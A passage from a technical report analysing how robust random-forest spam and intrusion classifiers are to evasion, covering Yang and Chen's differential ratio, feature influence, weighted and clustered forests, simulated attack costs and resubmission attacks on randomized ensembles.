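d(A, n) = |p₊(mostly positive group) − p₊(mostly negative group)| · |n| / |T|

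If one group is empty, the ratio is zero.

For example, suppose a node has three branches. The first has 300 connections, 240 of them attacks; the second has 200, with 120 attacks; and the third has 500, with 50 attacks. The first two branches form the mostly positive group, in which 360 of 500 connections are attacks, a share of 0.72. The share in the third branch is 0.10. If half the training data reaches the node, the differential ratio is (0.72 − 0.10) × 0.5 = 0.31 (calculated for this report).

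This version doesn't always agree with the original formula when there are only two branches. If 90% of the inputs in one branch and 60% in the other are positive, the original formula gives a difference of 0.3. This version gives a ratio of zero because both branches are mostly positive (derived here). Zero makes sense if both branches end in leaves, because the tree labels inputs positive in both. Higher up in the tree, zero may be too low, since later splits can still lead to different labels.

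### Running time

Calculating the ratio takes little computation because it only needs the training counts at each node. A program goes through every tree once, which takes time proportional to the number of trees times the number of nodes in the largest tree. Training the forest takes time of order mMN log N, for m features, M trees and N training inputs. Yang and Chen note that a tree normally has far fewer nodes than there are training inputs, so the calculation adds little to the training time. Even a fully grown tree with two branches per split has fewer than 2N nodes (derived here).

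### Using the ratio to train a forest

Yang and Chen use the ratio mainly in a method they call the weighted random forest. They first train an ordinary forest and calculate d(A) for every feature. Each feature then gets a weight

w(A) = exp( −r · d(A) / c(A) )

where c(A) is the cost of changing the feature and r controls how much the defender cares about robustness. They then train a second forest from scratch. At each node, the program considers a random subset of the features as usual, but multiplies each feature's split score by its weight before choosing the best. Training two forests roughly doubles the time.

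A defender who knew all the attackers' inputs and how the attackers would alter them could calculate c(A) exactly. This is rarely possible, so Yang and Chen use the feature's weight in the attacker's cost function instead.

If r is 0, every weight is 1 and the second forest is an ordinary random forest. If r is positive, a feature's weight decreases with its ratio and increases with the cost of changing it. The forest therefore relies less on low-cost features that are likely to flip the answer.

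With r = 1.5 and a cost of 1, a feature with a ratio of 0.53 gets a weight of 0.45, and one with a ratio of 0.01 gets a weight of 0.98. The first feature needs a score about 2.2 times as high as the second's to be chosen for a split (computed here). For example, if their information gains are 0.40 and 0.20, the weighted scores are 0.18 and nearly 0.20, so the program picks the second feature even though it is less informative.

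Yang and Chen use the exponential function to keep the penalty moderate. If the weights were inversely proportional to the ratios, the second feature's weight would be 53 times the first one's. The forest would then hardly use the first feature, even though features with high ratios often separate positives from negatives best. With r = 1.5 and a cost of 1, no weight can fall below 0.22, because the ratio is never above 1 (computed here).

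A high cost can offset much of the penalty. At a cost of four, which Allagan and colleagues assign to website changes that take weeks, the feature with a ratio of 0.53 would have a weight of 0.82 instead of 0.45. If the attacker can't change a feature, its cost is infinite and its weight is 1, however high its ratio (computed here).

The weights come from the first forest, so they don't reflect how vulnerable each feature is in the second. If r is very large, the second forest largely avoids the features that were vulnerable in the first and relies on others, which then become vulnerable. Yang and Chen advise starting with a small r and increasing it gradually until accuracy or the number of changes attackers need begins to drop significantly.

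Other methods build in robustness by choosing, at each node, the split that does best under the worst possible attack. Buijs says this can be slow and lists feature weighting among the few alternatives. Weighting is simpler because it doesn't simulate attacks during training, but for the same reason there is no proof that the second forest withstands them.

### Grouping trees, and why the ratio certifies nothing

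Yang and Chen also use the ratio to decide which trees should vote on each input. They link trees that share features, and the strength of each link is the sum of the shared features' differential ratios. Spectral clustering then divides the forest into groups with few links between them. For each input, the classifier picks q trees at random from every group. Trees that share only features with low ratios can end up in different groups, because attackers gain little from changing those features.

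This selection has a certified bound, but the bound uses critical counts and would hold for any grouping. If no feature appears in more than l groups, changing k features can affect at most k·l·q of the selected trees, and Theorem 1 applies with that number as t1. With ten groups, one tree selected from each, and no feature in more than one group, an input with ten positive votes keeps its label after any five features change. But in the ordinary Spambase forest, the most used features appear in so many trees that they would probably be in most of the groups. If a feature is in more than five of the ten groups, the theorem can't certify that the label survives a change to even one feature (computed here).

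The differential ratio, which Yang and Chen consider more realistic than Theorem 1, gives no worst-case bound. A low ratio can't rule out an attack that needs few changes, because the ratio is an average over the training data. If only 1% of the training emails reach a node, the ratio there is at most 0.01, but a spammer whose email is among that 1% may need only one change to flip the tree's vote.

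## What the differential ratio misses

The differential ratio compares two groups of training emails, one in each branch of a split. Both groups can have the same share of spam even though every email would get a different label in the other branch.

### A ratio of zero for a feature that always matters

A hypothetical filter labels an email spam when its subject line and body are in different languages, where each is in either English or French. Feature A is whether the subject line is in English, and feature B is whether the body is. A rule like this, which gives a yes when exactly one of two conditions holds, is called exclusive-or.

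Suppose the four combinations are equally common in the training data and the tree tests A first, then B. Half the emails with an English subject line are spam, and so are half of those with a French one, so A's ratio at the root is |0.5 − 0.5| × 1 = 0. Yet a spammer who translates the subject line always gets the email through. Translating the body works just as well, but B has a ratio of 0.5, because each of the two nodes that test it receives half the data and separates spam from legitimate mail perfectly. If the tree tested B first, their ratios would swap (all ratios computed here).

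An ordinary training program would build this tree only by chance, because it chooses each split for its immediate improvement, and splitting on either language alone gives none. Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024), in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators*, prove that on exclusive-or and similar functions this kind of training, including random forests, fails unless the number of examples grows exponentially with the number of features.

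Programs that look further ahead do find such rules. *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) describes one called LicketySPLIT, which scores a split by how well an ordinary tree would do below it. In one constructed case, it predicts almost perfectly, while an ordinary program picks weakly informative features and does barely better than a coin toss. A defender who uses a look-ahead program has more reason to distrust the differential ratio.

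Ordinary training can still lead to a milder version of the problem. Suppose only 40% of the bodies are in English, while the subject lines are still evenly divided. Then 60% of the emails with an English subject line are spam, compared with 40% of the others. A has an information gain of only 0.03, but B has none, so the program puts A at the root. The ratio is 0.2, although changing A still flips every label (computed here).

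### Influence

A feature's influence is the standard measure of how often it matters. For yes/no features, this is the probability that flipping the feature changes the output on a random input. Michael Ben-Or and Nathan Linial introduced it in 1985 to study how much a few cheating players can affect a jointly tossed coin. *Boolean PCSPs through the lens of Fourier Analysis* (2026) gives two extreme cases. If the output is the exclusive-or of all the features, every feature has an influence of 1. If the output copies one feature, that feature has an influence of 1 and all the others have 0.

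The differential ratio has a precise relation to influence if the features are independent, each leaf contains only one class, and the training data has the same distribution as new inputs. For any yes/no feature A in a single tree,

sum of A's ratios over the nodes that test it ≤ influence of A ≤ share of inputs for which the tree tests A

The proof (derived here) starts with the emails that reach a node testing A. The features are independent and the tree has not tested A before, so the emails in the two branches have the same mix of all the other features. The difference in the share of spam between the branches must therefore come from A.

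Suppose we switch A from "no" to "yes" in all the emails at the node, and a share g of them changes from legitimate to spam while a share l changes from spam to legitimate. The labels of a share g + l flip, but the shares of spam in the two branches differ by only |g − l|. The differential ratio at the node is this difference times the share of all emails that reach the node, so it can't exceed the share of all emails that reach the node and flip there. Each path tests a yes/no feature at most once, so adding up the ratios over the nodes that test A counts no email twice, and the total is at most A's influence.

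The upper bound is simpler. If the tree doesn't test A on an email's path, changing A has no effect on that email.

If switching A to "yes" pushes labels in only one direction at each node, then either g or l is zero and the sum of the ratios equals the influence. *Provable guarantees for decision tree induction* (2020) similarly states that for monotone functions, in which adding a feature can never turn a positive output negative, a feature's influence equals its correlation with the output. Many spam filters are probably close to monotone in most of their words, so the differential ratio should do reasonably well on them.

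A third example is a tree that tests feature A, then tests either B or C depending on the result, and labels the email spam if that second feature is present. The three features are independent, and each is present in half the emails. The table compares the quantities for this tree and the two language filters (computed here).

| Tree | Feature | Largest ratio at a node | Sum of ratios | Influence | Share of inputs tested |
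|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Languages, 50% English bodies | A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| | B | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Languages, 40% English bodies | A | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| | B | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, then B or C | A | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| | B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| | C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Yang and Chen use the largest ratio in each tree, not the sum. For B in the language filters, the sum gives the exact value and the maximum gives half of it. Under these assumptions, the maximum can understate but never overstate how often a feature flips a tree's answer. The sum would not exceed 1, because nodes that test the same yes/no feature lie on separate paths. This bound can fail for numerical features, which a tree may test several times on one path.

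The differential ratio can also be a poor guide to flips when leaves are not pure. Suppose a tree has only one split, with 51% spam in one branch and 49% in the other. Its ratio is 0.02, but the branches have different labels, so crossing the threshold always flips the prediction (computed here). If both leaves are labeled spam, the ratio can be well above zero even though crossing the threshold never flips the prediction.

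### Correlated features

Words in real emails are strongly correlated, which can make a harmless feature look dangerous. Suppose words A and B each occur in half the emails, and 90% of emails contain both or neither. An email is spam exactly when it contains B. Some trees in a random forest won't have B available at the root and may split on A instead, then test B in both branches.

The shares of spam at the root are 0.9 and 0.1, so A has a ratio of 0.8. But deleting A never changes the label, since the tree goes on to test B whatever the outcome at the root. B decides every label but has a ratio of only 0.5 (computed here). A's influence is 0, which is now less than the sum of its ratios, so the lower half of the chain fails. The upper half still holds, because correlation cannot make an untested feature affect the label.

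The ratio is misleading here because it compares emails that differ in more than one word. Emails with A usually contain B as well, so the spam share reflects both words, but an attacker who deletes A leaves B in place. In the weighted random forest, the defender would therefore penalise A more heavily than B, when B should get the heavier penalty.

### Which branch holds the spam

Even with independent features, the ratio doesn't account for how many positives an attacker could disguise. The dollar-sign node in tree f1, whose branches are 90% and 10% spam, has a ratio of 0.44 however its 1,100 emails are divided between them. The 90% branch holds 100 emails, so an attacker could disguise 90 spam emails by moving them to the other branch. If it held 1,000, the attacker could disguise 900 with no change in the ratio.

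Swapping the sizes of the branches also leaves information gain unchanged, at 0.19 (computed here). The swap turns a node with 83% spam into one with 17%, but the entropy formula treats the two labels alike.

The other branch of the dollar-sign split contains 100 spam emails, so Yang and Chen are wrong to assume that a spam email at this node is probably in the branch with the larger share of spam.

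A simple correction is to multiply the ratio by the share of the node's emails in the branch with more spam. This gives 0.40 for the large branch and 0.04 for the small one. If the features are independent and crossing the threshold only makes emails look more legitimate, these figures equal the shares of all emails that change from spam to legitimate, 800 and 80 out of 2,000 (derived here).

Influence has a similar fault, because it counts flips in both directions, and a spammer gains nothing from turning legitimate mail into spam. Suppose a filter labels an email spam if it contains at least one of ten suspicious words, and each word independently occurs in 5% of emails. Adding or deleting one particular word changes the label whenever the other nine are absent, which is the case in 0.95⁹, or 63%, of emails, so the word has an influence of 0.63. A tree that checks the ten words one after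 another would also give the word a differential ratio of 0.63. But most of these flips come from adding the word to a clean email. Only 3.2% of emails contain this word and none of the others, so deleting it would get about 8% of the spam through (computed here).

*A Resolution of Friedgut's Conjecture on Influential Coalitions* (Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani, 2026) defines an influence towards a fixed output, which suits attackers better. It is the probability that someone who controls the feature can obtain the desired output, minus the probability of getting that output without controlling the feature. For the label "legitimate" and one of the ten words, this influence is the 3.2%.

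The result also depends heavily on which inputs the defender averages over. If each word occurred in half of all emails, its influence would fall from 0.63 to 0.002, because a typical email would contain about five of the words. *Boolean PCSPs through the lens of Fourier Analysis* notes that measuring influence only on uniformly random inputs is usually insufficient, because such inputs rarely have very few or very many features present. Real emails contain very few of the words a filter checks for, so a defender should estimate influence from actual mail.

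### One tree against the vote

Yang and Chen average the ratios over the trees, but an attacker needs to change the majority vote. Suppose 40 trees in a forest of 100 test only feature A, the other 60 test only feature B, and each tree has two leaves with spam shares of 0.9 and 0.1. The average ratios are 0.32 for A and 0.48 for B. Changing A flips 40 votes on every email but never changes the result, while changing B always changes it (computed here). An attacker would have no reason to change A, even though its average ratio is two-thirds of B's.

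Changing two features together can also flip a classification when changing either one alone would not, and no number attached to a single feature can describe this. Suppose a forest has 99 trees, and features A, B and C each decide the votes of 33. If all three features point to spam, all 99 trees vote spam. Changing one feature leaves 66 spam votes, still a majority, but changing any two leaves only 33, so the email is no longer classified as spam.

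With more features, the average ratio can also be much too low. For example, a forest might have 101 trees that each copy a different yes/no feature, where the features are independent and each is present half the time. No feature's average ratio can exceed 1/101, or about 0.01. But flipping a feature changes the forest's output whenever the other 100 votes are split evenly, which happens on 8% of inputs. Its influence on the forest is therefore eight times its average ratio (computed here).

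The lecture notes *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) show that, for a monotone voting rule, these influences add up to the expected lead of the voters who agree with the outcome over those who don't. The sum in this case is 8.0, so an attacker who picks the right features needs about 4.5 changes on average to overturn the result (computed here). Majority voting has the largest sum of any monotone rule on an odd number of voters. Individual features therefore have high influence compared with other monotone rules, but an average input is also further from a tie.

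*Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of chosen features on the whole ensemble at once. The trees' thresholds divide the input space into regions, and the ensemble gives the same output everywhere within a region. The method counts the regions from which an attacker can shift the output by more than a set amount by changing only the chosen features. A small example with two trees and two features has nine regions. If the attacker may move the first feature across one threshold and the output must shift by more than 80, two regions count, with outputs of −15 and 70.

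This measure would handle the exclusive-or filter correctly, since changing the subject line alters the label in all four regions (computed here). But it takes a lot of computation. Naik and colleagues tested their program, XCount, on 3,194 problems with ensembles of up to 100 trees. XCount only estimates the count, to within 10% with 90% confidence. It solved 1,552 of the problems within the 30-minute limit for each, while the best of the other programs solved 721.

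The count also gives every region the same weight, whether it contains half of all emails or none. The size of a shift in the output doesn't determine whether the label changes. Someone defending a spam filter would want to weight the regions by how much mail falls into them and count only label changes from spam to legitimate.

### Every short tree has an influential feature

A defender might hope to train a tree in which no feature has much influence. O'Donnell, Saks and colleagues (2005), in *Every decision tree has an influential variable*, prove that this is impossible for a short tree if the features are independent and both labels are reasonably common. Their inequality is

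4 · P₊ · (1 − P₊) ≤ Σ δ(i) · Inf(i)

where P₊ is the share of inputs that the tree labels positive, δ(i) is the share of inputs for which it tests feature i, and Inf(i) is the feature's influence. The left side is 1 if half the inputs are positive, and it shrinks as one label becomes rarer.

The sum of δ(i) over all features is the average number of features the tree tests per input, so the largest influence is at least the left side divided by this average. If a tree labels half its inputs positive and never tests more than d features on a path, some feature has an influence of at least 1/d, which is 10% for ten tests. The best previous general bound was on the order of d/2^d, which shrinks far faster as the tree gets deeper.

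The proof compares two random emails, x and y. It runs the tree on x, then builds a mixed email that takes the tested features from x and everything else from y. The tree gives the mixed email the same label as x, since the tree tests only features that come from x. The proof then replaces the tested features one by one with their values from y, in the order the tree tested them, until the mixed email is identical to y.

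If x and y have different labels, at least one of these replacements must have changed the label. Each replacement puts a fresh random value into an otherwise random email, so its chance of changing the label depends only on the influence of that feature. A feature is replaced only if the tree tests it, which happens with probability δ(i). Adding up these chances over all features gives the inequality.

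O'Donnell and colleagues define a feature's influence as twice the probability that the output changes when the feature is redrawn at random, rather than flipped. For a feature present in a share p of inputs, this is 4p(1 − p) times the influence measured by flipping. The two are equal when p is one half and theirs is smaller otherwise, so the guarantee also holds for flips.

The tree that tests A and then B or C shows that the bound can't be improved for two tests. All three features have an influence of 0.5, and the right side of the inequality is 1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1 (computed here). A has this influence even though its differential ratio is zero.

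The weighted random forest therefore can't penalise features enough to bring every feature's influence below 1/d in a balanced tree with at most d tests, though the penalties do change which features the trees rely on. If each feature is present half the time, flips in the two directions are equally common, so changing the most influential feature turns at least 1/d of all positives negative (derived here). In a tree with five tests, changing that feature would let at least a fifth of the spam through.

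The theorem assumes that features are independent. When they are correlated, it can fail if influence is measured by flipping one feature. Suppose three words always occur together, half of all emails contain them, and each word determines the votes of a third of the forest. A single tree with at most three tests could calculate this vote, yet changing one word never alters the outcome (computed here). *Sharp phase transition for the random-cluster and Potts models via decision trees* (2017) extends the inequality to a class of positively correlated features, and *An OSSS-type inequality for uniformly drawn subsets of fixed size* (2022) proves a version for inputs with exactly k of n features present. Such extensions generally need another definition of influence. For example, when every input has exactly k features present, flipping one produces an input that never occurs.

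The bound is also much weaker for a forest than for its trees. One large tree could calculate the forest's vote by working through the trees in turn, but it might need to test every feature. For 57 independent features and evenly split labels, the bound then guarantees only that some feature has an influence of at least 1/57, or about 1.8% (derived here).

An attacker can do more by controlling a group of features. Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani describe a 1988 theorem about rules that take n independent yes/no features and give both outputs equally often. For any such rule, an attacker who controls a certain group of features, numbering on the order of n/log n, can force either output on almost all inputs. The attacker sees the other features before setting these, as a spammer editing an email does. The theorem gives only an order of magnitude, so we can't use it to work out how many of 57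 features would be enough.

With more than two values per feature, the attacker may no longer be able to choose the output. Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani prove that some group of the order of n/√log n features can always force one of the two labels, but it may not be the label the attacker wants. In a spam version of their example, a filter has 100 features, each with 100 equally likely values, and accepts an email only if none of the values is 0. An attacker who controls one feature can block every email by setting it to 0. However, controlling ten features can raise the share of accepted emails only from 37% to 40% (computed here).

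## Observed attack costs in the spam and intrusion experiments

In 2018, Yang and Chen simulated attacks on spam filters and intrusion detectors to estimate how many changes an attacker would need. A defender can calculate critical counts and differential ratios from the trees alone, but neither gives this number. On the spam data, attackers needed about twice as many changes against Yang and Chen's best forest as against an ordinary one. However, the simulated attacker was weak, and stronger attacks have since eliminated the gains reported for another defence that picks classifiers at random.

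### Data, methods and attacker

Spambase contains 4,601 emails, of which 1,813 are spam. The intrusion data comes from a honeypot at Kyoto University, a decoy system that attracts intruders. Yang and Chen took connections from December 2015 and removed duplicates and enough normal traffic that attacks made up half the sample. This left 45,390 connections, each with 14 features, such as duration and the number of bytes sent.

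They compared six methods:

- an ordinary random forest
- a weighted random forest, which uses the differential ratio to penalise vulnerable features
- a clustered forest, which is a weighted forest that also draws a random selection of its trees for each input
- a weighted forest that penalises features for their information gain instead
- a single decision tree
- averaged logistic regression, which adds up the features using weights averaged over many models, each trained on a random subset of the features

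The simulated attacker first uses some malicious inputs to learn which features most often change the classifier's decision. For each new input, the attacker then follows that order, replacing one feature value at a time with the average for legitimate inputs until the classifier accepts the result. With incomplete knowledge, the attacker learns the order from 50 inputs separate from those it later disguises. With complete knowledge, it can learn the order from all the malicious test inputs, including those later used in the attack.

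The attack cost is the number of changed features. Yang and Chen ran each experiment 20 times and averaged the results.

### How the clustered forest picks its trees

For each input, the clustered forest draws q trees from each of its s groups. In the three-tree spam filter, f1 and f3 would form one group because both test dollar signs, and f2 would form the other. If the filter draws one tree from each group, it always pairs f2 with f1 or f3 and never uses f1 with f3, the pair that is easiest to fool.

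The guarantee rests on the fact that k changes can affect at most k·l·q of the selected trees if no feature appears in more than l groups. On Spambase, Yang and Chen used ten groups and drew five trees from each. Of these 50 trees, 25 positive votes are enough to keep the label, so a unanimous vote can lose 25:

5·k·l ≤ 25, and therefore k·l ≤ 5

For example, if some features appear in two groups, a unanimous vote certifies that the label survives two changes. On the Kyoto data, with five groups and five trees from each, the limit is k·l ≤ 2. Drawing more trees from each group hardly helps, because the number of votes the attacker can affect grows in proportion to the total (all computed here). With only 14 features, the Kyoto trees share many of them, so the vote probably guarantees nothing.

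When fewer trees vote, the attacker usually needs more changes, but the forest misses more malicious inputs. On Spambase it missed considerably more, so Yang and Chen chose the largest selection of trees they had tried. On the Kyoto data the detection rate hardly changed, so they chose the setting that required the most changes from the attacker.

Yang and Chen set the strength of the feature penalties, r, in a similar way. The best value was about 1.5 for Spambase and 4.0 for Kyoto, where a few features were extremely vulnerable. They describe no separate data for choosing these settings, so the results may slightly overstate how well their methods work.

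### Results

The table compares the ordinary forest with the clustered one. The averages are for attackers with incomplete knowledge, who could change as many features as they needed.

| Measure | Ordinary forest | Clustered forest |
|---|---|---|
| Average changes needed, Spambase | 4.1 | 8.9 |
| Average changes needed, Kyoto | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| Attacks that succeed with up to four changes, Spambase | 64% | 35% |
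| Attacks that succeed with up to three changes, Kyoto | 95% | 55% |

The clustered and weighted forests caught nearly as many malicious inputs as the ordinary forest. All methods mislabelled fewer than 10% of legitimate inputs, though a mail filter that blocks close to 10% of legitimate mail would be unusable.

Although the average was 8.9 changes, about a third of the attacks on the clustered forest succeeded with four or fewer, and a spammer can choose to send the emails that are easiest to disguise.

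The evidence that the differential ratio works better than information gain comes mostly from Spambase. On that dataset, the forest weighted by the differential ratio came second to the clustered forest. The forest weighted by information gain did worse than both, and on the average number of changes it did worse even than averaged logistic regression. On the Kyoto data, all three weighted methods needed about the same average number of changes, and when attackers had complete knowledge, the success rates were the same for the differential ratio and information gain.

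Some of the difference on Spambase could come from the scale of the two scores. For the dollar-sign and "000" splits in trees f1 and f2, the information gains were lower than the differential ratios, so with the same r, information gain would give milder penalties. Yang and Chen report one best r per dataset, not per method, so it's hard to tell how much this matters.

### Why the simulated attacker needs too many changes

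The costs observed with this attack are probably well above the minimal evasion cost, because the attacker changes features in the same order for every input and never undoes changes that turn out to be unnecessary. If the first three features on the list don't affect the vote on a particular email, the attacker still changes them, and all three count towards the cost.

The replacement values are also a problem. Suppose a word has a share of 0.5 in one legitimate email in ten and doesn't appear in the others, so its average share is 0.05. If a tree treats any share above 0.02 as a sign of spam, setting the feature to the average doesn't help the attacker, but deleting the word would (computed here). Some of the Kyoto features are categories, which have no average, and Yang and Chen don't explain what the attacker does with those.

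These faults matter more because they probably raise the attack cost by different amounts for different forests. A fixed order works well against a forest that relies on the same few features for most emails. The weighted forest spreads its decisions over more features, so the best order probably varies more from one email to the next. An attacker who adapted the order to each email might therefore close some of the gap between 4.1 and 8.9.

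The clustered forest also makes the attacker's learning phase less reliable. If the forest draws new trees for every trial, the attacker may record a feature as decisive when the forest just happened to draw trees that were easier to evade. But the attacker also gets a new draw after every change and needs only one favorable draw to evade the classifier.

Yang and Chen looked for a better attack. Learning from up to 200 inputs instead of 50 made little difference, and a strategy that always made the change that lost the forest the most votes did worse, which they suggest was because it got stuck more easily. But this only shows that their attack beat the alternatives they tried. In tests by Calzavara and colleagues, two changes were usually enough against an ordinary Spambase forest, which suggests that attacks needing far fewer changes exist.

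*Decision-based Evasion Attacks on Tree Ensemble Classifiers* reports that attackers can easily evade a random forest using only its decisions, and that forests can be even more vulnerable than support vector machines, which in their simplest form add up weighted features. This seems at odds with the claim in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* that attacks of this type are usually ineffective against trees. How easily a forest can be evaded seems to depend a lot on the attack, which is another reason not to treat the cost of one attack as a property of the forest.

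Real attackers might also need more changes than the simulated one. Yang and Chen let the attacker change any feature and count every change equally, which they acknowledge is a simplification. Malware authors, for example, can't remove the part of the program that does the damage.

### Sending the same email again

With random selection, a disguised email no longer has a fixed label. It has a certain probability of getting through, and the attacker can send it again. If this probability is 10%, the chance that at least one of ten copies gets through is

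1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

provided the filter makes a new draw each time. A filter that always used the same trees would give all ten copies the same answer.

An attacker can try to get past a random classifier by submitting the same input until it is mislabelled. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this the Nag Factor, after children who keep asking until their parents give in. If the classifier labels the input correctly with probability p, it is right N times in a row with probability p^N, which falls towards zero as N grows unless p is exactly 1. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the classifier or improve the input between attempts.

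Random selection can even let through emails that the full forest would always stop. If 55 of 100 trees label a disguised email spam, a vote of all the trees blocks it every time. If the filter instead draws 50 trees at random, ignoring the groups, fewer than 25 of them vote spam in about 12% of draws. Over ten attempts, the email has about a 70% chance of getting through at least once (computed here).

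The guarantee for the clustered forest has the same weakness. It covers only the trees just drawn, so a unanimous vote on one draw guarantees nothing about the next. To rule out repeated attempts, the defender would have to prove that every possible draw still has enough positive votes after k changes. Yang and Chen don't prove this.

Lucas and colleagues tested repeated attempts on a defence that labels an image by majority vote over randomly altered copies, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The more often the attacker resubmitted an image, the fewer images the defence labelled correctly on every attempt, even when each vote used 100 copies. Resubmission had no effect on a version that always applied the same alterations.

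Further experiments tested whether randomness helps against attackers who know the whole model and can optimise their changes. The random and fixed versions of the majority-vote defence were about equally robust once at least five copies voted. A second defence also performed almost identically with and without randomness.

The third defence removes possible manipulations from an image by adding noise and then cleaning it up. Under attack, it labelled 88% of images correctly when the noise was random, but 67% when the noise was always the same. Alternating between two fixed noise patterns raised this to 83%, and using three eliminated the gap with random noise. Lucas and colleagues conclude that the robustness comes mostly from the clean-up, but the completely fixed version still lost a sizeable 21 percentage points.

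Randomness may still help against attackers who have to learn from the classifier's answers, because it makes those answers less reliable. Lucas and colleagues cite earlier work that found such a benefit. The attacker in the 2018 experiments has to learn this way, so the higher attack costs against the clustered forest may partly reflect a real benefit. But a spammer can resend an email almost for free, and the experiments didn't account for that.

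### Stronger attacks on randomized ensembles

The best evidence of how much vulnerability a weak attack can miss comes from image recognition. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020), Pinot and colleagues proposed choosing at random between two neural networks for each image. They trained the second network on images altered to fool the first. In tests, the pair seemed about 15 percentage points more robust than a single network trained to resist attacks.

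Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, found that the gain came from how the defence was tested. The standard attack tries to increase the average error of the two networks. For simple linear classifiers, they proved that this amounts to attacking a third classifier that may not be in the ensemble. The attack can then fail against both real classifiers, even though either would have been easy to fool.

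Their own attack goes through the networks one at a time and keeps a change only if it doesn't make the ensemble more accurate on average. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 images classified correctly under attack, for ResNet-20, a small type of network. Attacks could change each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255.

| Classifier and attack | Correct under attack |
|---|---|
| Single network, standard attack | 45.7% |
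| Random choice of two networks, averaged attack | 61.1% |
| Random choice of two networks, attack by Dbouk and Shanbhag | 40.7% |

Against the better attack, the random pair was less robust than the single network for all five types of network and all four image collections tested. The best policy was always to use the first network alone.

When Dbouk and Shanbhag put extra effort into the old attack by restarting it from ten random points, the ensemble appeared slightly more robust than before, at 63.0%. The stable results in the 2018 spam experiments, where learning from more inputs changed little, are therefore weak evidence that the simulated attack was good.

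*Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) shows that attacking the average of several classifiers can be arbitrarily ineffective. It also shows that finding the best attack on them is NP-hard when the number of classifiers grows with the number of features, even if the classifiers are linear and there are only two labels.

In a follow-up, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out when random choice between two classifiers helps. Let η₁ and η₂ be the shares of inputs on which an attacker can make each classifier fail, and let P be the share on which the attacker can fool either one but never both with the same change. Random choice beats the better of the two classifiers exactly when

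P > |η₁ − η₂|

The best policy is then to choose each classifier half the time, which reduces the attacker's average success to (η₁ + η₂ − P)/2. This can't be lower than half the success rate against the weaker classifier.

The example email and trees f1 and f2 meet this condition if the spammer may change two features. One change fools f1 and two others fool f2, but fooling both takes three. The spammer always succeeds against either tree alone. If the filter picks one of the trees at random, each attempt succeeds half the time, and at least one of four attempts succeeds 94% of the time. But if the filter accepts an email only when both trees classify it as legitimate, the spammer never succeeds with two changes (computed here). The protection comes from the trees using different features, and choosing between them at random loses some of it.

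The condition is harder to meet with image classifiers, because a change that fools one classifier often fools the other. Dbouk and Shanbhag nevertheless developed a method for training randomized ensembles that withstood strong attacks. The ensembles were about as robust as the best alternatives but needed much less computation, because only one network runs for each image. This claim is more modest than the one made in 2020.

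Even these evaluations may overestimate robustness. Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre (2025), in *Lattice Climber Attack*, set out two properties that an attack on a random mixture of classifiers should have, and found that existing attacks don't have both.

These figures come from neural networks and small changes to many pixels, so they can't be applied to forests and word counts. Nobody appears to have repeated the 2018 experiments with a stronger attack.

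### More recent random ensembles

Researchers continue to propose classifiers that choose their members at random, and the tests often have similar gaps. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensemble Classifiers by Diversified Feature Selection* (2024) describes a set of support vector machines from which three are chosen at random to vote on each input. The training method selects features for both accuracy and resistance to evasion. Attackers who knew only some of the training data, or had to use similar data, needed almost twice as many changes to evade this classifier as to evade ordinary support vector machines when the task was detecting malicious PDF files.

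Attackers with full knowledge still found the PDF detector considerably harder to evade, but on spam the random ensemble was only about as robust as an ordinary ensemble of support vector machines. Even this result may overstate the random ensemble's robustness, because the attack followed the average of the individual classifiers, much like the attack that failed in the tests by Dbouk and Shanbhag. The comparison with their tests isn't exact, since three classifiers vote here instead of one.

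*Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues, 2026) presents a method closer to the clustered forest. It scores each feature by how much a trained classifier depends on it and how well the classifier tolerates small random changes to it. It then trains several smaller models on subsets of the highest-ranked features, with random noise added to the data, and picks about a third of the models at random for each input.

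The experiment used 600 artificial inputs with ten features. An attack that searches for the classifier's boundary by submitting inputs always succeeded against a single support vector machine, but only 32.5% of the time against the new ensemble. In 78% of cases, the attacker needed more queries against the ensemble. Without an attack, the ensemble's accuracy was 96.5%, compared with 94.2% for the single machine.

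Without random choice, the attack's success rate rose only to 35.6%, so random choice accounts for about 3 percentage points of the 67.5-point reduction. Without feature selection, the success rate rose to 51.5%. Random choice had a greater effect on the number of queries. The ensemble needed more queries than the single classifier in 78% of cases with random choice and 65.5% without it.

The attack also relies on a binary search, which repeatedly halves the range containing the boundary. If the classifier gives a wrong answer by chance, the search continues in the wrong half. An attacker could repeat each query and use the most common answer, but Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues don't report testing this. They acknowledge that artificial data may not reflect real applications and that they didn't compare the method with other robust designs.

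Half of the smaller models use the features that rank highest on the same combined score, so they all share the top feature. With ten models and three votes, all three models drawn can use this feature. Counting the models that a change could affect would then not certify robustness to even a single change (derived here).

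## Exact attack costs and how they are summarised

The simulated attacks of 2018 gave only an upper bound on the minimum cost for spammers to evade the forests. For a fixed set of trees, a solver can find the lowest-cost way to disguise a given email and prove that it is the lowest. This gives one cost per email, so a defender comparing two filters has to summarise hundreds of costs in one or two numbers.

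### Evasion as an optimisation problem

Kantchelian and colleagues turn the search into a mixed-integer linear program, a problem of minimising a weighted sum under linear equations and inequalities, where some variables must be whole numbers. General-purpose solvers exist for such problems. Their program has one yes/no variable for each threshold test and one variable for each leaf.

Tree f2 from the three-tree spam filter needs five variables (worked out here):

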